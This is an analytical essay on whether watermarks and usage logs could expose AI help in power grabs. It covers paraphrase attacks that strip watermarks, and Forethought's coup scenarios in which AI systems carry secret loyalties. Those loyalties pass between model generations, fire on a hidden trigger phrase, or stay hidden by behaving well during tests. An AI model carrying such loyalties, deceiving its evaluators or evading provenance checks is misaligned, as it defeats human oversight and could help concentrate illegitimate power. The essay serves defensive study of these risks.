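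| No signed note | Very little | The file never had one, or a conversion removed it |
| Match in stored outputs | The provider has a record of a very similar output | The sender copied it from somebody else |
| No match | That provider probably has no similar text on record | A person, another provider's model or an unlogged model wrote it |

A rule that demanded a watermark would also be easy to cheat. Somebody with a plan from an unlogged model could ask a marked model to translate or rephrase it, and the plan would then look like the product of a logged model. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. The provider might have a record of the translation request, but that record would not be public, as a logged false certificate is, and it would not show who first generated the plan or with which model.

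### Who can check for a watermark

Most recipients could not apply such a rule. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people cannot test for Claude's watermark and that AI companies closely guard their detectors and keys. Secrecy protects the watermark, because anyone with the key could reword a text until its watermark score fell below the detection threshold, or choose words that gave a human text a high score. A log's signature avoids this problem because the public key that checks a receipt cannot create one.

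An outsider might try to detect the watermark without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude with a published test. A SynthID-type watermark makes the same few preceding words favour the same next words each time. The test prompts a model to copy a sentence containing a certain number and then pick one of four words, such as fruit names. Repeating this with different numbers checks whether the preferred word shifts.

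The test worked on a small open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked himself. It found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1 across ten configurations, although Anthropic says that model is watermarked. Experiments on the open model showed one way the test can miss a watermark. Some watermarking software does not mark a sequence of words that has already appeared, to avoid repeating the same choice. If the software also counts words in the user's prompt, it leaves out the watermark where the test measures.

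A redesigned test found a shift on Fable and none on two Claude models that Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time. Desyatirikov recorded the result as inconclusive under the plan he had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others. When Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, one developed a shift of the same size. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, though an unmarked open model also produced a shift that large.

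### What rewriting does to a mark

In the 200-token example, suppose someone paraphrases the text and only 80 tokens keep their original green-list pattern. At 70% green, those contribute 56 green tokens. The other 120 are green about half the time and contribute 60. The total is 116, the score falls to 2.26, and the detector no longer flags the text.

Researchers have known about this problem since the early watermarks. The 2023 paper on stored outputs introduced a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. Text rewritten with DIPPER evaded a watermark detector and three detectors that look for typical AI phrasing. Later theoretical work proved that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting, according to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026). The proof doesn't establish how well a mark survives the modest effort that most people would make.

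Recent tests suggest that one automatic rewrite is often enough to hide a watermark from its detector. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for models that pass each token to a few of many internal components. A small model from another family, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrased every marked text once. The detector then caught 34.9% of the texts from one marked model and 57.0% from the other, and flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts. On a similarity scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two answers that a model wrote to the same prompt scored only 0.13. A person who paraphrases a plan in this way therefore keeps most of its meaning.

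*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports lower figures for marks on openly released models. The test used 200-token passages and a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. The detectors caught 25% to 32% of marked passages after another model rewrote them once, and 12% to 17% after three rounds of rewriting.

The same paper also reports a more favourable result using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. After a DIPPER rewrite, the paper's own method still had an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The two results used different rewriting models, so they are not directly comparable. AUC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag a large share of human-written texts, while a recipient who wants to refuse texts has to choose a single threshold with few false alarms.

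*CORE-BREW* (2026) proposes a watermarking method that is more robust to moderate edits, but acknowledges that sufficiently aggressive rewriting can destroy most word-level watermarks, including its own. Anthropic says that light editing probably will not remove Claude's mark completely but that replacing every word will.

Paraphrasing can hide the use of a marked model, but text from an unmarked model has no mark to remove. If a recipient accepts only marked text, paraphrasing mainly hurts honest users, whose text can lose its mark and be refused. In the *WoE Wrote It?* test, a single paraphrase left between 43% and 65% of marked texts with no identifiable source.

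### Models that apply no mark

A text watermark is usually added by the software that turns the model's scores into words. Whoever runs that software can leave this step out, including a person with a downloaded model or a provider serving itself or its allies. Researchers have also built watermarks into a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that downloaded copies produce marked text too. But a user who wants to avoid the mark can choose an unmarked model, such as an older one.

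Customers can sometimes weaken a mark by accident. Anthropic lists six older Claude models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark when the customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The provider may still have fully logged the use, so a missing mark is not good evidence of unlogged use.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as artificial. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms that this extension has ended, so the duty now covers older systems too.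 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026). Nobody has to retroactively label content produced before 2 August.

The Act does not prescribe a particular technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. For images, audio, video and text inside a formatted file, it generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. For plain text longer than 200 tokens, it calls for only the watermark, and notes that the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long texts. To compensate, it allows providers to restrict the detector to verified expert users.

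The Code makes it optional for providers to keep a record of outputs, the measure closest to a log. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes this record as an extra mechanism that needs a registry database. So a provider can follow the Code without being able to tell whether a given text is in any log.

The Commission's guidelines also exclude many outputs. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists source code, translations, short items such as captions, and standard editing that does not change the meaning. In the example of the party official, the provider would not have to mark the program that sorts the membership list. It would have to mark a long strategic plan, but the official reads the plan alone and nobody tests it.

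Article 50 does not require anyone to refuse unmarked content. It places duties on providers and on professional users who publish deepfakes or certain texts about public affairs. It does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The law aims to help readers recognise AI content that carries a mark, and it can do that even if readers can infer nothing from a missing mark.

### Where a recipient can insist on a signature

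Marks are more useful when a recipient decides in advance to accept only items that carry one. A newspaper could accept photographs of a protest only from cameras that sign their images. It would then have good reason to refuse unsigned photographs, because honest photographers know the rule and can buy such a camera. A government registry could likewise reject any order without a valid official signature, just as the grant agency counts only assessments in signed bundles.

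With this approach, the newspaper would lose pictures from witnesses with ordinary phones and pictures whose metadata disappeared when they were reposted. It would also have to guard against photographers who use a signing camera to photograph an artificial image on a screen. A newspaper that has already published a fake may find these drawbacks acceptable.

Large platforms already use marks to label content, which is a milder step than refusing it. According to Hamit, Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it detects industry-standard signals or when the poster discloses the use of AI. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos through disclosures, detection systems and marks. A video without a signal appears as usual.

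A signature on an official document proves who issued it but not how it was written. If a minister signs a decree that an unlogged model drafted, the registry will accept it because the signature is valid. To refuse unlogged drafting, the ministry would have to require a record of all drafting by people and models, for example by accepting only documents written in an editor that logs every change. An employee could still get around this by retyping an unlogged model's answer.

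## Which ways of using AI to seize power need no outside acceptance?

A person who wants to seize power can use AI to plan, search the law, sort surveillance data, find flaws in software, design weapons and develop new AI models without showing the results to anyone who could refuse them. Each use produces information that the person can act on in private. Outsiders see only a later step, such as a lawsuit, a cyberattack or a new AI product, which need not reveal what the AI contributed.

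### The report on AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Forethought is a research institute that studies AI strategy. Its authors worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They identify three risk factors:

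- Singular loyalty: a leader replaces soldiers, civil servants or employees with AI systems that obey only that leader. People can refuse an illegal order, and these systems would not.
- Secret loyalty: somebody builds an AI system that appears to serve its users but covertly serves one person or group.
- Exclusive access: a few people control AI with superhuman skill in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and nobody else has anything comparable.

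AI systems with either kind of loyalty become dangerous when a powerful institution, such as an army, deploys them. Someone with exclusive access to a model doesn't need an institution to deploy it, because they can ask it for help and read the answer alone.

Forethought also divides the paths to power into two groups. In the first, a leader uses military AI by commanding loyal robots, activating a secret loyalty, hacking autonomous weapons or secretly building new ones. The second includes conventional coups and backsliding, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power from inside the political system. Backsliding can end in an executive coup, when no effective check remains. "Power grab" is a broader term for any illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of political power by a person or small group.

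In April 2025, the authors held that AI would need to be far more capable than it was then to notably raise the risk of coups. They noted broad disagreement about when AI might surpass human experts, but said that many researchers and industry leaders considered it plausible within five or ten years.

In August 2025 Davidson discussed the report in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He had been surprised by how persuasive models already were, but he expected them to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics. A computer can check a program or a proof at once and use the result to train the model, whereas a political strategy plays out slowly in a complicated society.

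*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more alarming account of hacking. It argues that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, is the first to make a coup by hacking military AI feel like a near-term threat. The post is one person's argument and reports no new tests. A coup of this kind also requires armies to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, which a better hacking model does not bring about.

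### Plans, legal arguments and lists of people

A plan for a power grab covers whom to approach, in what order and when. The leader uses it, perhaps with a few advisers. As with the party official's plan, the first outsider involved is the first person they approach, and that person hears only a request.

Advice on timing is even harder for outsiders to notice. They see nothing if the model recommends waiting until after an election, and an event on a day it recommended could have happened on any other day.

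Forethought expects advanced systems to think much faster than people. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works 24 hours a day instead of 8 would do 30 days of human thinking in one day. A leader could then have a whole strategy reworked overnight after an opponent's move.

A leader can have an AI search the law and write a memo on powers the government has but rarely uses, gaps in constitutional safeguards, or grounds for a case against a particular person. Laws are mostly public, so nobody has to release any data for the search. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused for lack of staff, a limit that cheap AI labour would remove. No outsider is involved until the leader confronts a court, legislature or defendant with the result, and they judge the argument on its merits, whether a person or an AI found it.

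In one variant, a leader needs military AI systems, rather than people, to accept an order. An army might train these systems to follow the letter of the law because people do not trust them to interpret its spirit. The systems might then accept an argument based on a loophole that human officers would dismiss. Forethought warns that a leader with exclusive access to strong models and plenty of computing power could search for such arguments in advance. The military systems would receive only the order and its justification.

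AI can sort surveillance data, including messages and records, into a short list, such as a ranking of officials by their loyalty to the leader. The leader's office uses the ranking to decide whom to promote, move or watch. The first outsider this affects is an official who doesn't get a post and never learns of the ranking. A government already holds many records about its own staff, so it may not need to ask anyone else for the data.

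Rulers had strategists, lawyers and informers long before AI. Outsiders never had a check on this private work, but the staff did, because any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. AI can reduce the number of people who know about the work. Reviewing the files of 100,000 officials at one hour each would occupy 56 people for a year, assuming the average American working year of about 1,800 hours. A model could do the same work without involving anyone else.

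### Software flaws and weapon designs

Searching software for flaws produces a list of weaknesses and sometimes a program that exploits them. An attacker who has a copy of the software can run the search without touching anyone else's computers. The first outsider involved is the operator of the system that the attacker later breaks into.

Defenders need the same list, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Forethought therefore doubts that developers can easily train a model to help defenders without also helping attackers. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos. According to *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, it gave access only to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme that includes Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase.

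Attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, so defenders can counter this private use even if it was never logged or detected. The drawback, as the post argues, is that one private company decides which organisations get the chance to protect themselves.

Weapons research produces designs, simulations and instructions for manufacture. The organisation that asked for them uses them, and outsiders become involved when they have to supply materials or when they notice a factory or a test. Building a significant military force has always taken many people a long time, which made it visible. Forethought worries that AI able to do both the thinking and the manual work could replace those people. Outsiders might still see a factory for general-purpose robots without knowing that its owner could quickly convert it to make weapons.

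In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its workforce, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the company's robots to make thousands of small drones and takes over the capital city. Investors, suppliers and regulators would see nearly all of that build-up, but not the design of the drones.

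This path depends on machines that can replace factory workers, so it is further from present technology than using AI to write a plan or a legal memo. Davidson told AXRP that a faster version, in which a small automated site quickly produces decisive weapons, relies on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI.

### Research that shapes the next model

AI research inside a developer produces training data, code and decisions about how the next model will behave. The developer's employees, or other AI systems that have replaced them, use these outputs. Customers first encounter the result when they use the finished model, and they see its answers but not the data or instructions behind them. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, customers never encounter it.

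Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could spread from a company's AI systems to the military's. A chief executive first replaces employees with AI systems that obey only him. He tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually a secretly loyal generation helps develop systems for the military. The military can test what it buys, but the executive's original instruction may be several generations old, and no other human ever saw it.

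Training an AI model to deceive users about its intentions would have been hard to hide in April 2025. Forethought reported that researchers could already do this, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed.

### The executive coup, line by line

In all six uses, a private output leads to a decision, and the decision leads to a step that outsiders can see. They can resist that step, but it doesn't show that anyone used AI, so they can't refuse it because the use wasn't logged.

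Forethought describes an executive coup mostly through the leader's actions. The middle column of this table adds the private use of AI that could lie behind each one.

| Step in the scenario | Private use that could feed it | What outsiders meet |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Planning, with whatever AI he already has | A public reorganisation |
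| He alone gains access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman political and legal skills | None yet, but later uses can now stay private | Perhaps nothing, outside the agency |
| His party wins landslide victories through finely tuned messages | Planning: which voters to target, and with what | The messages |
| He puts the population under surveillance | Sorting the data | Often nothing, until he acts on the results |
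| He takes selected opponents to court | Searching the law and ranking opponents | A lawsuit with a legal basis |
| He carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which people attribute to a foreign power | Searching for software flaws and planning the deception | Failing services and a false explanation |
| He invokes emergency powers | Searching the law and choosing the moment | A declaration that cites a real emergency |
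| He dissolves the legislature and installs his own body | Judging when the opposition is too weak to respond | The dissolution |

Four of the six private uses could appear in this story. The story doesn't require new weapons, and AI research would happen inside the new agency, out of sight.

A single visible step, such as a lawsuit, can reveal little about an abuse of power. Suppose 100 politicians have broken the same rule on declaring gifts, and the government sues ten of them, all from the opposition. Each judge sees a valid case against one defendant. No court receives the list of the 90 whom the government chose not to sue, which is the evidence of abuse. A journalist could reconstruct part of that list by comparing cases, but a log of the leader's legal research would show the selection directly.

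The first step is the most exposed because the head of state creates the agency in public, before he has exclusive access to anything. A legislature could block the agency or require that other people share the access. After the second step, the agency that runs the models answers to him, so his own staff would control any log it kept.

### When the user also runs the model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal version may lack safeguards that the public version has, and certain employees or other AI systems may have privileged access to it. The company can also use it for its most valuable work, including AI research. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their strongest systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in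 use, because automated research would help the leading company extend its lead.

Private use is hardest to check inside an AI developer, where the same people run the model, use its outputs and keep its records. The party official who used a hosted model at least depended on a separate provider. If a developer's executive asks for an unlogged run, the engineer who could refuse works for the executive, or may be another AI system. The company would be the claimant, believer, verifier and arbiter in Trillian's Claimant Model.

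Regulators might be able to inspect how a company uses AI internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some explicitly include internal use. But a regulator that demands records gets the ones the company chose to make and has little to compare them with. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which found that "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

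Colleagues are the other possible check, as long as the company still employs them. Davidson told AXRP that an executive might hesitate to insert a secret loyalty into a model because some employees have tools for examining it closely, and the company may hold records of the training data that it can't quietly delete. A stored copy of the model could also reveal the loyalty years later, when somebody invents a better test. A company can keep its tests from the team that trains the model, so that nobody can train the model to pass them.

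These checks work against secret loyalties because the model remains available to examine. They do much less against a strategy memo that an executive reads and deletes. This is one reason Forethought wants developers to log their internal use of AI and have others review it.

A company also has more to hide than a head of state does. A president can pursue loyal systems openly by arguing that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. A company that wants systems in someone else's army to be loyal to it has to make that loyalty undetectable. Davidson thought this might prove too hard, since armies use many specialised systems and their contractors review designs. But the president's advantage applies only to the visible steps, since either could plan in private.

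### How much is good advice worth?

To seize a country, a plotter needs soldiers, officials, voters or buyers to go along at some point, or enough force to do without them. On this view, the need for cooperation or force is what limits a power grab, and better advice changes little. An ambitious general can already get clever advice, but he still needs troops who will follow him.

Some of Davidson's own remarks to AXRP support this objection. He said a president whose army consists of robots that obey only him needs no brilliant strategy, because the next step is obvious. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether exclusive access to strong AI would be enough without loyal systems in place, Davidson called the question "basically unclear". He said the most obvious use of that access would be to ask for advice on getting loyal systems deployed. Forethought also grants that AI's advantage in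 politics is uncertain, because more researchers reliably produce more technology, but it is less clear that more strategists produce better strategy.

Whose cooperation a plotter needs depends on the plan. Forethought cites coups that succeeded with very few soldiers. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. In both cases the rest of the army did not stop them. A plotter who knows who must act and who need only stand aside can approach fewer people.

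A better plan and a loyalty ranking can make a plot much easier to keep secret. Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. A plot of n people then stays secret with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 13% for 100 people. If a better plan needs only 30 people, the probability rises to 55%. If a loyalty ranking also helps the plotter choose people with a 1% chance of talking, it rises to 74%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how these two private outputs could help the plotter before anyone outside the plot has seen them.

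The historical cases don't show how far AI could reduce the number of people a plot needs, because the small groups of soldiers in Dahomey and Ghana managed without it. Coups also tend to happen in countries that mix democracy and autocracy, and they are rare in mature democracies. Davidson described the American military as very strongly opposed to breaking the law, so plotters there might still be refused even if they got better at choosing whom to ask.

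The reply is more convincing for backsliding, which Davidson described as a long power struggle between a leader and the institutions that limit him, with Venezuela as the main example. Such a struggle gives the leader many chances to pick a better moment, ally or legal argument. Even then, AI advice helps him most if his opponents lack it, since judges, legislators and rival parties with equally good models could plan their own moves. Forethought therefore recommends sharing strategic capabilities as widely as possible.

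AI advice can also deter a plotter. Davidson suggested that, until quite late in its development, a company's AI might conclude that a secret loyalty carried a serious risk of discovery. An honest assessment like this would be as private as a plan, so outsiders would never learn that it had prevented anything.

### What researchers have measured

The clearest evidence concerns software flaws. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could discover and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. The post argues that this shrinks the "minimum viable coalition" for disruptive attacks, because a small group would need less expertise. The coalition shrinks because AI replaces skilled people, which does not depend on better political strategy.

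Davidson recalled a persuasion study that compared AI-written Reddit posts with posts by people. He remembered the AI ranking near the top percentile but said he was unsure of the details. Filan understood that the University of Zurich researchers would not publish the study because the forum's rules did not allow AI to pose as a person. This is weak evidence, and persuasion isn't a private use, since somebody has to read the message.

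AI developers were already using AI internally when Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025. They cite a 2024 report that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. This shows that models were helping to build software, which is much less than shaping a successor model's loyalties without a colleague noticing.

None of these measurements compares a leader who has an AI strategist with one who does not. Such a comparison would be difficult because the result of a political plan may take years to appear, and many other things will have influenced it by then. Davidson expects the same problem to slow the training of AI strategists.

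## Which power grabs need other people to go along, and what do those people check?

A plotter can plan alone, but most power grabs need soldiers, officials, voters or suppliers to go along. Whether a log of AI use would help these people refuse depends on why they would otherwise cooperate.

### Content, authority and origin

People go along with something because of its content, the authority behind it or its origin. A voter accepts content when an argument about taxes changes her mind. A soldier accepts authority when he drives to the capital because his commander ordered it. A museum checks origin when it refuses to buy an ancient statue without papers tracing it to a legal excavation.

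The same person may make all three checks. A judge weighs the argument in a legal brief, checks that the person who signed it is allowed to appear in court, and may ask whether an AI model drafted it.

A browser can refuse a certificate that has not been logged. People could refuse unlogged AI output in the same way only if they checked where it came from, because an argument is just as strong without a record of the AI use behind it, and an order binds a soldier no matter who drafted it. Among the people a plotter may need, courts have gone furthest in asking about AI use, and buyers of AI systems are best placed to demand a record.

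### Who can refuse in a coup?

The philosopher Hannah Arendt held that no government has ever rested on violence alone. In a passage reproduced in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Forethought likewise starts from the idea that power is spread across society because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. If this is right, many people can refuse to cooperate, including clerks and drivers who never meet the ruler. Thousands of people refusing at once can stop a government from working, though a single refusal achieves little.

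In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh gives a narrower answer, for the hours in which a coup succeeds or fails. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what he expects the others to do. Other scholars had treated them as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections among officers, which the more popular side wins. According to Orbach's (2017) review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, officers in Ghana told Singh that their politics had little to do with their choice. They wanted to end up on the winning side and to protect their soldiers.

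A small calculation shows how this can override an officer's own preference. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer 100 points, that staying loyal to the government is worth v points to her whatever happens, and that she puts the coup's chance of success at p. Joining gives her −100(1 − p) on average, and staying loyal gives her v − 100p. She joins if

p > 0.5 + v/200

If she mildly prefers the government, with v = 10, she joins once she thinks the coup has more than a 55% chance of success. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why plotters work so hard to raise p. They seize the main radio station and announce that they have already won. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes the aim as convincing officers that almost everybody in the military supports the coup and that any resistance is minor.

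A stronger force can lose for the same reason. According to Singh, the coup plotters in the Soviet Union in 1991 had more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the impression that their opponents' troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates loyalty. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they miss the July 1944 plot against Hitler. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow rebel generals while Hitler lived. When the radio announced that he had survived, even the plot's supporters began to abandon it. In the formula, an officer with v = 100 needs p to exceed 1, so no broadcast can win her over. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a similar objection about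 Ghana in 1967, where the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-level officers still arrested them.

A log of AI use would help little in either account. An officer in Singh's account wants to know whether other units have joined. A plotter might send her an AI-generated video of a general pledging support, and a mark on that video could expose it as artificial. If the video has no mark, she still doesn't know whether it is real. She would learn more from telephoning the general, or from a signature that only the general could make, and both of those check authority rather than AI use.

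### Orders and decrees

A soldier who receives an order can check whether the person giving it has the right to do so and whether the order is plainly illegal. A civil servant can check whether the right minister signed a decree and which law it relies on. Both can make these checks without knowing who or what wrote the text.

The Japanese army's revolt of February 1936 shows how authority can decide whether a revolt succeeds. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. Some senior generals sympathised, and undecided officers were starting to think the rebels might win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard himself if it did not. According to Orbach, nobody with influence could support the rebels after that.

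A parliament could pass a law that no order is valid without a record of how staff and AI models prepared it. Soldiers would then have a reason to ask for the record. But having one would show only that somebody had recorded the drafting, and an illegal order with a record would still be illegal. The leader's own office would keep the record unless the law gave that job to someone else. Troops with minutes to decide are more likely to look at what the order tells them to do than at its record.

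### What a persuaded audience checks

A leader who wins elections through propaganda needs an audience to accept the message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, to test how well AI persuades people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them. They weren't told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

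| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed by 4.1 points when they tried again.

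In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with whether listeners thought the other party had made things up.

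These are large effects for one conversation, but they faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would have to reach people who can leave at any time, many of whom would also be hearing from the other side.

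Evidence is mixed on whether people resist a message more when they know an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. A survey of earlier research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI, especially when the comparison label named a human expert.

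A log receipt would probably matter less to an audience than such a label does, and it would come too late, since a message affects people as they read it. A social network or telephone company could demand receipts before delivering messages, but that would block messages people write themselves.

### Courts that ask about AI

A leader who prosecutes opponents needs a court to accept the case. Courts can set conditions for what they accept, and many now ask about AI. In 2023, a federal judge in Texas issued the first standing order on AI in court filings. Hundreds of American judges have since issued or amended orders, rules and guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

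In *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) found that 19 of the 249 require parties to disclose AI use and 167 have no AI policy. One of the 19 is the Federal Court, which since December 2023 has required a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that contains AI-generated content.

Almost nobody declares AI use in Federal Court filings. According to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included the declaration. If AI had written part of just 1% of the filings, there should have been about 280 declarations. Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, reports Crampton saying that more than half the room raises a hand when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI.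 That is weak evidence about court filings, since lawyers also use AI for other work.

Two American studies suggest that such use is common among people who sue without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for typical AI phrasing in federal complaints from two broad categories of case. Among complaints written without a court template, the share with this phrasing was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than the earlier baseline. *Pro Se Automation* applied an AI detector to a random sample of 1,600 complaints, and the flagged share rose from essentially zero before AI to more than 18% in 2026. Both studies infer AI use from style, which works for estimating a total, but a judge who assessed a single complaint this way would sometimes accuse someone who hadn't used AI.

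Courts therefore mostly catch undisclosed AI use through its errors. In June 2025 the Federal Court (2025) dealt with an immigration lawyer, acting for a family named Hussein, who had cited cases that didn't exist. He admitted using AI only after the court issued four directions. The judge, who learned of the undeclared use only because the cases were fictitious, wrote that the real issue was the failure to declare it and ordered him to pay $100.

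The following month, in Lloyd's Register Canada v Choi, the Federal Court (2025) went further. It had ordered a man without a lawyer to produce a decision he had cited. The decision did not exist, and he said he had written down the wrong reference. He admitted using AI tools but still filed no declaration. The court removed his motion from the file and awarded $500 to the other side. This resembles a browser refusing a certificate, except that the court accepted the document first and found the problem later.

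American courts have taken the same approach. One appeal court suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026 after they passed off invented citations as typing errors, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) uses a public database of cases in which AI invented material, and counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Vaquill sells legal software, and the count depends on what the database's keeper finds. Even a perfect count would omit AI-written filings with correct citations.

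The courts settle for this because they want to protect the content of filings, and they treat its origin as a warning sign. Crampton said the declaration is meant to let the other side look harder at citations and evidence. Under the court's direction, a declaration will not in itself count against the party who makes it. Ontario does not ask about AI and instead makes lawyers certify that every authority they cite is authentic, however it was found.

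A court could accept only documents that come with a log receipt, but a litigant could get around this by retyping an unlogged model's answer in a logged editor. Current methods are also least likely to catch a head of state who prepares a prosecution with an excellent private model, because the citations would be real and a government lawyer would sign the papers.

### A buyer testing an AI system

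An army buying an AI system can refuse it before it has any effect, and this is the last good time to find out whether the system has a secret loyalty.

Buyers mainly test what a system does, which is a check on content. Suppose a secretly loyal system behaves normally until it receives one phrase out of a million. An inspector who tries 10,000 of those phrases at random has a 1% chance of finding the right one. Inspectors can do better by examining the system's internal workings, but Forethought warns that the seller may not give them enough access. One company may also be so far ahead that nobody else has the expertise to vet its products. A capable system could also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

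Tests of behaviour can miss a hidden loyalty, so the buyer has good reason to ask how the product was built. It could make the sale conditional on a record of the training data, the code and the instructions given to any AI systems that helped to build it. The buyer is much better placed to insist on this than the reader of a memo. Every AI system has a training history, so a seller who cannot produce a record of it owes the buyer an explanation. Military buyers also write detailed contracts, which a company must meet to make the sale.

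The seller could still omit the one instruction that mattered, such as an executive's order to an earlier model. But that instruction could only affect the product through data or code, which are harder to hide. If the training is reproducible, an inspector can repeat some of the recorded steps, and a different result would show that the record is incomplete. If the results match, the inspector would still have to find the harmful examples in an enormous dataset.

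A buyer also needs to be able to refuse a system. An army that depends on one supplier and fears a rival may accept a system with gaps in its record. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent companies, which would make refusing easier. None of this helps if the head of state wants the army's systems to obey him personally, because the buyer is then part of the plot.

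### Suppliers of parts, materials and DNA

A group that wants to build weapons may need chemicals, machine tools or electronic parts. Suppliers of sensitive goods commonly ask who the customer is, where the goods are going and what they are for. They have little reason to ask which software the customer used to design the device.

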